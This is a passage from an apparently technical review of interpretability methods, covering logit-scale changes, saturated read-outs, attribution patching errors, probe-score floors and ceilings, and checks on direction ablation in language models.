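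*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules in a prompt, guarded against this automatically. It counted a patch as flipping the answer only if the two possible answers together held at least 0.30 of the probability. The scrambled model in the example would fail this test, because two tokens out of 50,000 would together hold 0.00004. The paper also reported $R$ as a graded measure, and the same guard would be useful there because $R$ doesn't measure how much probability the rest of the vocabulary holds.

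### Logit scale changes between checkpoints

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 2 doubles every margin but leaves every top-ranked answer the same. A researcher might count a fact as known when the model's margin exceeds 2. If the margin is 1.5 at one checkpoint and the logits double by the next, the margin rises to 3 and passes the threshold, although the model's ranking of the answers is the same.

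Some change in the scale of the logits during training is unavoidable, because an untrained model's logits are almost equal and it cannot lower its loss much without spreading them out. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) derives, for one transformer variant, that logits are smaller at the start than during training.

The clearest measurements come from outside language modelling. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) trained predictive-coding networks, an alternative design for neural networks, with either cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, or squared error. The average margin was 2.69 with cross-entropy and 0.49 with squared error, but the networks' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well. Their scores on AUROC, a ranking measure for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, were 0.842 with cross-entropy and 0.836 with squared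 error.

*Seeing the Options* (2026) tests a model that picks one of several visual candidates or abstains if none fits. With the same logit threshold for all 25 checkpoints, the rate at which the model abstained when no candidate was right had a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points across checkpoints. Setting the threshold at a fixed quantile of each checkpoint's own scores reduced this to 4.9 points. The AUROC was 95.69% in both cases, so most of the variation came from where the threshold fell rather than from how well the checkpoints ranked the cases. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement over a language model's pretraining, though Pythia's checkpoints would make one easy.

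One way to adjust for scale is to divide by each model's own median margin, as *Caliber* (2026) does when comparing image classifiers. If we do the same for an ablation, a loss of 2 logits in a model with a median margin of 10 becomes 0.2, and a loss of 0.5 logits in a model with a median margin of 1 becomes 0.5, so the smaller raw effect is the larger relative one. The recovery score $R$ also cancels a common scaling factor, because the factor appears in both its numerator and its denominator.

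Division also has drawbacks. At early checkpoints the median margin, or the denominator of $R$, can be close to zero, and small errors then produce enormous ratios. Division also removes scale, which is a real property of the model. If users sample answers according to their probabilities, a model with doubled logits behaves differently. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities, partly because models differ in their absolute logit scale and because logits reveal components that push an answer down when its probability is already near zero. For a series of checkpoints, it is safest to save the raw margin, the median margin used for scaling, and the log-probability of each answer. Saving them takes almost no extra effort once the model has run.

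### A second outcome for the same patch

A saturated read-out can still vary. If it has no room to move in the expected direction, the remaining changes may be mostly noise, which looks much like the results of a faulty patch.

Reblitz-Richardson faced this ambiguity with Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment swapped activations between matched requests that differed in moral content, then measured how far the model moved along its refusal direction. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the swap shifted refusal by −0.083, with a consistent sign. In Llama, the shifts were positive in some cases and negative in others, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

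As expected, the swap consistently changed the model's moral judgement of the request, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, so the patch was affecting the model. The problem was the refusal outcome, because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the objectionable requests before any intervention. The scatter also grew as the requests became more severe and refusal approached its ceiling.

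This check works only if the patch should change the second outcome and that outcome is not already near its floor or ceiling. If neither outcome changes, the result is inconclusive, because the patch may be broken or both outcomes may be saturated. A clear change in the second outcome rules out a completely broken patch, but doesn't prove that the patch carries the information that matters for refusal. The case for saturation also depends on the high refusal rate before the patch. How often the check would mislead is unknown.

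For Llama, Reblitz-Richardson identified the reverse patch as a cleaner experiment than repeating the same one with more samples. The reverse patch removes harmful content, so it can lower refusal from its ceiling.

### Gradient approximations on flat stretches

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in large models. Attribution patching replaces these runs with one calculation of the gradient, the slope of the read-out with respect to each activation. If $M$ is the read-out, $a$ the current activation and $\delta$ the change that a patch would make, the true effect and its approximation are

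$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

Attribution patching approximates a patch's effect by extending the local slope in a straight line. In the two-answer model with probability as the read-out, a patch that moves the margin from 6 to −6 lowers the probability by 0.995. The curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only $12\times0.0025$, or 0.03, and misses 97% of the effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how consistent circuits are, states the general rule that the approximation is unreliable wherever the gradient at the clean activation is close to zero, because the score is then small however much the component matters.

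Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the slope along the path between the two activations. In the example, four evenly spaced points at margins of 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5 have an average slope of 0.080, giving a predicted fall of 0.96. More points bring the estimate closer to the actual fall of 0.995.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with measured ablations on a Pythia-70M model at the end of training. McCann replaced the output of each of the six blocks with its average and measured the effect on loss over eight text sequences. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.05 with the estimates from attribution patching and 0.98 with those from integrated gradients at 32 points. On five small transformers trained on bracket sequences, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 for attribution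 patching and was above 0.9995 on all five for integrated gradients.

Six blocks are very few for a correlation. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.05 would run from about −0.8 to 0.8. The effect sizes are better evidence, because attribution patching predicted effects 10 to 100 times smaller than those measured. As McCann points out, the integral of a slope along a path equals the total change by definition, so integrated gradients must agree with the ablation if the calculation uses enough points. The 0.98 correlation therefore shows that 32 points were nearly enough, and does not independently confirm what the blocks do.

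McCann attributes the failure to small, noisy gradients in a fully trained model, but that may be only part of the cause. Training drives the gradient with respect to the weights towards zero on average, but the gradient with respect to the activations on one text can remain large. Replacing a whole block's output is also a big change, so a linear approximation may be inaccurate even where the gradient is large.

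Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the approximation more widely, on 14 model-task combinations with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, and the curvature at the patched component hardly predicted the error.

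Changing the read-out can fix only part of the problem. Using the margin removes the flat stretches that the final softmax creates, but every attention head has its own softmax. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that an attention weight of $\alpha$ becomes large only once its underlying score has risen by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001 that is 6.9, and the local gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large rise.

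Zhang and Wang offer a warning score that needs no actual patching. It compares the curvature term, which attribution patching leaves out, with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the read-out. A score far below 1 suggests that the straight-line approximation is adequate. In the example with margins of 6 and −6, the score is about 6, a clear warning that it is not. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted fall only from 0.03 to 0.21, which is still far too small. The correction can also fail in real models, and can even make the estimate worse. On Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the indirect object task from 22% to 47%, while splitting the patch into five steps brought the error down to 18%.

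The score is a useful but imprecise detector of bad estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. Integrated gradients with ten points still had an error of 64% on factual recall in the same model. An exact integral would have no error, so either ten points were too few or the calculation differed from the patch in some other way. *EAP-GP* (2025), a method for finding circuits, picks a path that follows the model's gradients, because the straight path between two activations can itself run through a flat region.

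Attribution patching that works on one model may fail on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with direct patching on two robot-control models. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For $\pi_{0.5}$, attribution patching increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers, and for one type of change to the instructions it predicted a large positive effect where the measured effect was negative. Researchers who use gradients should therefore also patch a sample of components directly at each combination of model size and checkpoint, and compare the measured effects with the gradient estimates. The sample should include some components with small estimated effects, because a flat gradient can make a large effect look small.

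### Choosing items from the middle of the curve

Even a good read-out needs items on which the model's score is not near its floor or ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson recommends using a graded set of items that covers the point where the outcome changes, and taking most measurements where the outcome is near 0.5. Plotting the outcome across these items gives what psychologists call a psychometric curve, which in their work shows how often a person gives a response as the stimulus grows stronger.

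For grammatical number, difficulty could be the number of distracting nouns between subject and verb, so "The key to the cabinets near the windows is" is harder than "The key is". The researcher runs the untouched model on every difficulty level in each cell and plots accuracy, log-probability and margin against difficulty. The researcher can then run the ablation on the levels where accuracy is far from both chance and 100%.

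Choosing whole levels is better than choosing individual items. An item that scored near 0.5 on a noisy test may have done so by luck, and its score will tend to move towards its true value when the researcher measures it again, with or without an ablation. If researchers must select individual items, they should use separate measurements for the selection and the ablation.

Some outcomes rarely take intermediate values. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused almost all or almost none of the time on most requests, and only 5.6% of Reblitz-Richardson's items fell in between. In an early test, incriminating text at the start of the model's reasoning turned compliance into refusal in 7 of 7 cases, while excusing text turned refusal into compliance in 0 of 7. This asymmetry is weak evidence that the model can only become stricter, because the refusals started at their ceiling and 0 of 7 is compatible with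 a true rate of up to about 43%.

Reblitz-Richardson then varied the intervention instead of the items, using excusing text that ranged from weak to strong. The strongest version reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. A continuous read-out, the model's position along its refusal direction, also moved steadily towards compliance. This read-out avoided saturation, but the model moved as far along about one in five random directions, so the movement was not evidence about refusal in particular.

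When the middle exists, the whole curve is worth reporting, because a single point on it can suggest almost any effect size. Suppose each level of difficulty takes two logits off the margin, and an ablation takes off two more:

| Difficulty | Margin before and after | Probability before and after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4 | 99.8%, 98.2% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 98.2%, 88.1% | 10.1 |
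| 3 | 2, 0 | 88.1%, 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 4 | 0, −2 | 50.0%, 11.9% | 38.1 |
| 5 | −2, −4 | 11.9%, 1.8% | 10.1 |

A researcher would report a negligible effect after testing only level 1 and a very large one after testing only level 3. The two curves show that the ablation consistently makes each item as hard as an item one level up. If a later checkpoint does better at all levels, its curve shifts towards harder items, and so do the levels most sensitive to the ablation. An ablation tested only at level 3 could then appear to lose its effect during training, even though it still makes every item one level harder.

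## Reading probe scores against a floor and a ceiling

Probe accuracy can saturate just as a model's own accuracy can, and Xun's probes saturated early in Pythia's training. If every layer and checkpoint scores near 100%, the scores can't show which layer represents a variable best or when the model stopped learning it. Lower scores are also hard to interpret, because simple features of the text may predict the variable as well as the model's activations do.

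### Ties among saturated probes

Researchers often probe every layer, pick the one with the highest score and run their next experiment there. Jiang found that this choice can be arbitrary. One of Jiang's tasks was tracking how deeply brackets are nested at each point in a sequence. For every architecture trained on it, probe accuracy was exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, and the "best" layer changed with the random seed.

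For a small Mamba model, the selected layer was layer 2 for some seeds and layer 3 for others. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at layer 2 but did not reduce it at layer 3. Averaging over seeds would make this difference look like variation between trained models, when it came from ablating different layers. Jiang now uses the shallowest layer whose score is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. This makes the choice repeatable, but the chosen layer is no better than the others within that margin.

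Near-ties cause the same problem. Suppose 16 layers all have a true accuracy of 95%, and a researcher tests each on 200 sentences. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so if the errors were independent, the top layer would typically score 2.7 points above its true accuracy. Layers tested on the same sentences share some of their errors, which reduces this overestimate, but which layer scores highest still depends partly on chance.

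Different checkpoints can also get nearly the same probe score. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), another single-author preprint, probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes separated sentences with a morally loaded verb ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman"). Their average accuracy across layers was about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed afterwards, so most of the checkpoints were indistinguishable by this measure.

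### The floor, the ceiling and the recovered share

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes reading each probe score against two reference points. The scores are mostly $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that the probe's predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

Let $T$ be the variable the probe predicts, $O$ a set of inputs that the researcher declares to be simple, and $I$ the full input. The floor and ceiling are

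$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)$ is the variance that remains in $T$ once $O$ is known. They are the best scores possible from the simple inputs and from the full input. The recovered share is

$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

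No probe can score above the true ceiling except by chance, because the model computes its activations from the input. But a probe can score below the floor, making $U$ negative, if the layer has discarded some of the simple inputs.

Garg's main example is meta-analysis, the statistical practice of combining several studies of one effect. The models were small transformers with at most 794,000 parameters, and each problem contained 32 studies. For study $i$, the model saw the estimated effect and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which is the uncertainty due to limited data. The true effect also varied between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the model did not see. The appropriate weight for each study is

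$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}$$

so the model had to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates were scattered. The probe predicted the logarithm of the summed weights. Garg declared the sampling variances to be the simple inputs, and the full input added the estimates.

Garg then tested the trained models on noisier studies. For the largest model, the results were:

| | Original data | Noisier data |
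|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| $U$ | (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 | (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 |

The probe's raw score fell, but the best possible score fell even further, and the probe recovered about the same share of what was available. The raw scores alone would suggest that the model's representation got much worse. The small rise in $U$ is not evidence of improvement, since $U$ varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08. Garg could calculate both reference points exactly here because the data came from a known formula.

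The same raw score can also mean different things on different datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a variable that depends partly on sequencing depth (how thoroughly the cells were sequenced). The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Predictions from sequencing depth alone scored 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, so the recovered shares were similar, at 57% and 52%.

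For a fixed set of test sentences, a floor and ceiling computed from the text are the same for every layer and checkpoint, so $U$ rescales the scores without changing their order. This normalization shows how much room a task leaves for an informative probe score and makes scores on different tasks easier to compare. It doesn't make a saturated probe more sensitive, so two layers that both score 1.00 remain tied.

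### How headroom disappears

Headroom can vanish because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. For example, the floor for a grammatical number probe could be the score from the noun alone. In "The dogs slept", the noun already shows the number, so the floor is at the ceiling. In "The sheep slept", nothing in the sentence shows the number, so even a perfect reader would have to guess, which lowers the ceiling. "The sheep were asleep" leaves headroom because the verb shows the number when the noun doesn't.

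The ceiling also depends on which token the probe reads. Pythia and similar models process text from left to right, so at the token "sheep" the model has not yet read "were". The ceiling for a probe of grammatical number is therefore no higher than the floor at "sheep", but it rises above the floor one token later.

Garg proves an upper limit on the headroom $\Delta$ for each case. Let $Z$ be the hidden variable that the model has to infer, and $X$ the part of the input that could reveal it. If changing $Z$ by one unit changes $T$ by at most $L(O)$, then

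$$\Delta\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

When $T$ barely depends on $Z$, $L(O)$ is small and so is the headroom. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. The other limit is

$$\Delta\le\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{MI}(X;Z\mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

where $M$ is the most that $T$ can vary with $Z$, and $\mathrm{MI}$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much $X$ reveals about $Z$ beyond what $O$ does. If $X$ reveals little, the headroom is small however strongly $T$ depends on $Z$. Garg's name for this is weak identification.

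In the meta-analysis, noisier studies had a higher floor and a lower ceiling. Headroom fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and about four-fifths of that loss came from the lower ceiling, which reflects weak identification. A researcher who reports only the headroom can't tell which change caused the loss, and the remedy depends on the cause. A high floor requires test items whose simple features don't reveal the answer, while a low ceiling requires inputs that contain more evidence.

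### Published claims against a text-only floor

Garg also computed floors for four well-known sets of claims about language models. The floors for places, truth and user attributes used only short runs of letters or words from the input text, with no language model. These features contain almost as much information as the text itself, since the letters of "Paris" identify the city, but they lack knowledge of the world. A simple decoder has to learn where places are from the probe's training examples, whereas a language model has already learned this from its own training data. The headroom above such a floor therefore represents knowledge or computation that the model adds.

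The best possible score is hard to estimate in these cases, so Garg set the ceiling to 1. Scores for places are $R^2$ values, and the others are accuracies.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 70% to 77% |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 63% to 75% |
| Coordinates in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −17% to 4% |
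| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of statements from a new dataset | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Attributes of the user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | headroom too small |

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. Their claim holds up well for the world and the United States, but not for New York City, where place names often include boroughs and numbers that give away the location. The results for their similar claim about dates are mixed. On the larger Llama-2 model, the probes recovered 86% of the headroom for the release dates of entertainment works, 58% for historical figures and 54% for news headlines.

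Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that probes could read the board from its activations. A move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's floor used who placed each disc and when, but ignored all flips. Garg retrained a linear probe for black and white discs on the published model, and it scored below this floor, so it gives no evidence that the model tracks flips. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had shown that the model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for discs labelled this way closed almost all of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The claim that the model tracks the board therefore still holds, but a linear probe shows it only when discs are labelled by player instead of colour.

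Marks and Tegmark (2023) claimed that language models represent whether a statement is true. In two datasets of number comparisons, a decoder that used only the wording predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so high probe scores within those datasets are weak evidence for this claim. Better evidence is that probes trained on number comparisons also worked on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the wording-based decoder performed at chance.

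Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. Language models wrote the test conversations by playing users with a given attribute, and a decoder that saw only the text predicted the attributes about as well as the probes did. When Garg trained the text-only decoder on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had relied partly on one model's writing style. These data can't settle whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users, which would require conversations in which the attribute isn't apparent from the text.

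### Corrections that leave ties in place

Before Garg's proposal, researchers already used control tasks, untrained-model baselines and conditional probing to put probe scores in context. All three compare the score with what a probe could achieve without the representation of interest. Control tasks correct for memorization, untrained-model baselines for information in the input, and conditional probing for a chosen baseline, but none of them makes it easier to tell representations apart when accuracy is at its ceiling.

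Hewitt and Liang introduced **control tasks** in 2019 to detect probes that learn a task by themselves. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure for parts of speech. The researcher assigns each word a random part of speech, so that "river" might always count as a verb, then relabels the whole dataset and trains the same kind of probe on it. This probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. If a probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is 7 points, and memorization could explain much of the 97%.

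The control is most useful for powerful probes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained two-layer neural networks as probes and reported a "memorization fraction" of 0.72. Without a control, the result could have been mistaken for evidence about the model.

Selectivity is less helpful when probes score at the ceiling. If three layers all score 1.00 on the real task and 0.30 on the control, they all have a selectivity of 0.70 and remain tied. If two layers score 1.00 on the real task but 0.90 and 0.60 on the control, selectivity ranks them only by how easily a probe can memorize words there. An early layer could therefore look worse at grammar just because it still carries clear information about each word.

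A poorly chosen control adds little information. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) drew a new random label for every token, so nothing its probes memorized in training could help on test data. Control accuracy therefore stayed near chance, and selectivity showed the same pattern as raw accuracy. For example, one change between layers was 26.70 points in selectivity and 26.71 in accuracy.

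Controls can also target a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed hidden states from models' step-by-step reasoning to separate successful states from failed ones. Since a state's position in the reasoning could predict success, the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored above it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. This control amounts to a floor with position as the declared simple input.

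**Untrained-model baselines.** A probe on a randomly initialized network can do better than chance because the network preserves some information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared sentiment probes on BERT, an early language model, with probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. The scores from the copies form a null distribution, though with only 100 scores the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

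Untrained models can score well above chance. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method for finding features in individual activation dimensions scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on three untrained models and between 0.76 and 0.84 on the trained ones. Chance was 0.50, so comparing the trained models with chance would have overstated the effect of training by 0.10 to 0.18. This experiment did not use trained probes, but the same logic applies to them.

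Pythia's step 0 checkpoint is an untrained model that can serve as a baseline. It's only one random draw, however, and random layers may scramble information that is plain in the text. In another experiment in *Dead Salmons*, spatial information became harder to read linearly as word embeddings passed through random layers, with $R^2$ falling to about 0.38 by the last layer. A probe could beat that baseline and still find only information available from the words themselves, so a text-only floor is often the stricter test.

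**Conditional probing** (Hewitt et al., 2021) trains one probe on a baseline, such as the model's word embeddings, and another on the baseline and the layer together. The gain in score measures the information that the layer adds. Comparing a probe on the baseline with a probe on the layer alone can miss that information. For example, the embeddings and a later layer might each score 0.60 alone but 0.90 together. In that case, the layer has lost some information about the words and added some about their context, but only the combined probe shows the addition.

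The gain still depends on the headroom between the baseline and the ceiling. In Garg's meta-analysis, the gain measured with linear probes fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the noisier data, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 in both cases, although the drop in gain alone again looks like a damaged representation. If a baseline scores 94% and the ceiling is 96%, conditional probing can't show a gain of more than two points for any layer.

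### Methods that can separate saturated scores

To distinguish two layers or checkpoints that both score near 100%, a researcher needs a measure that can still differ between them. The available options are how quickly a probe learns, how accurate it is on a harder task, and how much noise it tolerates. Each measures something other than accuracy on the original task, so none can simply replace it.

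**Description length.** Voita and Titov (2020) measured how many bits someone would need to transmit the labels with a probe's help. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses their method, in which the code length amounts to

$$L=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{i>n_1}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $q_i$ is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label of example $i$. The sender transmits the first $n_1$ labels without a probe, using $\log_2 K$ bits each. A probe trained on those examples then predicts the next block. Labels it predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits to send, while labels it gets wrong take many more. The sender retrains the probe on all the data so far and repeats the process.

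For example, a two-class dataset might have 1,000 labels, the first 100 of which take one bit each to encode at either layer. At layer A, the probe learns quickly and the other 900 labels take 0.05 bits each, for a total of 145 bits. At layer B, the next 400 labels take 0.5 bits each and the last 500 take 0.05, for a total of 325 bits. Both probes may reach 100% accuracy, even though the code for layer B is more than twice as long.

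Description length can saturate too. In this example it can't fall below 100 bits, so layers where a probe learns the task from fewer than 100 examples would tie again. A smaller first block reduces this problem. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that codes of this kind also depend on the training procedure, so every cell needs the same optimizer, settings and order of examples. Reported compression is easy to misread because *Probing Subphonemes* divides the uniform code length by the measured one, while *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) inverts the ratio, so a higher number is better only in the first paper. Nobody seems to have tested recently how well description length separates checkpoints where accuracy has saturated.

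Researchers can also train every probe on so few examples that its accuracy falls in the middle of the range. This takes less compute than description length because it uses one point on the learning curve instead of a sum over the curve. Small training sets make scores noisy, so researchers have to average over several random samples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) instead fits the whole curve and reports a parameter for how early the error falls.

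Comparisons between model sizes need extra care with both methods. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so it has 512 weights for Pythia-70M and 5,120 for Pythia-12B. The probe may therefore learn at different speeds on the two models even if both represent the variable equally clearly.

Reblitz-Richardson made the moral task harder by using 200 pairs of sentences in which the verb stays the same and milder words change the meaning. In one pair, a woman lied to her parents either to protect or to humiliate her brother. The probe first succeeded on these pairs at around step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the original task. The harder task moved the informative part of the curve to later checkpoints, but it measures something different about what the model has learned.

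A harder task also needs its own floor. Individual words still predicted the label with 63% accuracy, because a word like "humiliate" hints at the label in any sentence. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three types of sentence construction and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. Writing the sentence pairs took about five rounds of revision. The ordinary test set had 40 pairs, or 80 sentences, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points near 75% accuracy.

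**Noise tolerance.** Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise had to be added to the activations to push a trained probe below 60% accuracy. This critical noise level can keep changing after accuracy has saturated. In one experiment, the researcher fine-tuned copies of a model on three kinds of text. Peak probe accuracy was 74% or 75% in each copy, but the average critical noise was 5.6 after training on repeated moral statements and 6.9 to 7.4 after training on the other two kinds.

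Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large. After rescaling the noise by activation size, the ratio was about 2, and much of the apparent change after saturation disappeared. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaled noise for comparisons between layers and raw noise within a layer. But activations can also grow during training, so comparisons of one layer across checkpoints should use rescaled noise too. The test is also coarse, with only five noise levels, each about three times the last.

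**Loss gradients.** Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, take a different approach. They use a probe to find the directions that represent a concept, then calculate how much of the gradient of the model's prediction loss lies along those directions. If the directions span $k$ of $d$ dimensions and contain a share $\pi$ of the squared gradient, the score is

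$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

minus the same quantity for a control task. Sixteen random directions out of 2,048 would contain about 0.8% of the gradient, so a share of 3.1% gives a value of 2 before the control is subtracted.

The team applied this to 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For several concepts, selectivity rose to a plateau while the gradient measure peaked and then fell, or peaked more than once. The gradient measure's first clear peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The measure therefore shows changes that saturated probes miss. But it measures how sensitive the loss is to the concept's directions, so a fall does not necessarily mean that the model represents the concept less well.

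### Where the recovered share can mislead

$U$ is only as accurate as the estimates used to compute it. When Garg used a linear decoder for everything in the meta-analysis, the estimated ceiling was 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82, and a linear probe with a score of 0.60 appeared to recover 95% of the headroom. Against the exact ceiling, the same probe recovers 73%. An underestimated ceiling always inflates a positive $U$, and the exact ceiling is usually unknown for real text. Setting the ceiling to 1 avoids this inflation but makes good probes look worse than they are.

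Underestimating the floor also inflates $U$, so the choice of decoder for the floor matters. For the black-and-white Othello board, the linear probe's $U$ was −0.30 against a floor from decision trees and −0.07 against a floor from a linear decoder. The probe shows nothing beyond disc placement with either floor, but in a closer case the choice of decoder could reverse the conclusion.

The floor also depends on which inputs the researcher declares simple. Garg tried three sets for Othello. Against a floor that used only the move number and the position of the square, a nonlinear probe recovered 72% of the headroom. Adding the last few moves reduced this to 68%, and adding who placed each disc reduced it to 45%. No single figure is the correct one, because each compares the probe with a different floor. The choice sometimes matters less. In a test on molecules, four increasingly detailed floors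 gave recovered shares between 69% and 71% for one of the two target energies. Garg recommends declaring the inputs before looking at the probe scores and reporting several nested sets when there is no obvious choice. Otherwise, a researcher could pick the floor that makes the result look best.

Small headroom makes $U$ unstable. With a floor of 94% and a ceiling of 96%, a probe score of 95% gives a $U$ of 0.5. If the floor were 93%, $U$ would be 0.67, and if it were 95%, $U$ would be 0. In the study of user attributes, one probe scored one point below the floor and had a $U$ of −0.24. When headroom is this small, it is better to report the raw score next to the floor and the floor's confidence interval. A cell with practically no headroom is out of range for the probe, and a cell whose score lies within the floor's interval is unresolved.

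Even a $U$ of 1 shows only that a probe can read the information. In the meta-analysis, the recovered share held steady on the noisier data, but the largest model's prediction error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator that knew $\tau^2$. Some of that increase was unavoidable because the noisier studies contained less information about $\tau^2$. The rest may have come from the model making poorer use of information it still represented, which probe scores can't measure.

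## Testing whether ablating a direction removed the information

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers often ablate the direction that the probe found. They train a linear probe at one layer and scale its weights to a direction $w$ of length 1. While the model runs, they remove the part of the residual stream $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

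After ablating the direction, researchers measure how far the model's accuracy on its task drops. They usually read a large drop as evidence that the model needs the variable, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the ablation removed the information from the layer. If it didn't, a drop near zero may only mean that the model used the variable from another part of the same activations, and a large drop may only mean that the model relied on this direction. Jiang tested the assumption, and it failed in every combination of task and model checked.

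### Refit the probe on the ablated activations

Suppose a variable $y$ is 0 or 1 and a layer stores it twice, so that $h=(y,y)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has the direction $w=(1,0)$, and ablating that direction gives $h'=(0,y)$. The original probe now fails, but a new probe trained on $h'$ can predict $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate.

Ablating the first coordinate makes the model fail its task if the later layers use that coordinate, and has no effect on the model if they use the second. The layer still contains $y$ after the ablation in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could perform the task without $y$.

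The check is to train one more probe on the ablated activations, at the same layer and with the same settings, and see whether accuracy returns. Jiang ran it on small four-layer models of five architectures, each trained on three artificial tasks with four random seeds per task, for a total of 60 runs. The tasks were the bracket-nesting task, tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far (parity), and tracking the result of a series of permutations of three objects.

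After Jiang removed one direction, the refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. The two exceptions were Mamba models trained on parity, and probe accuracy changed substantially in only one of them. In the first layer of the transformer trained on brackets, the ablation reduced the model's task accuracy by almost a third, but probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after.

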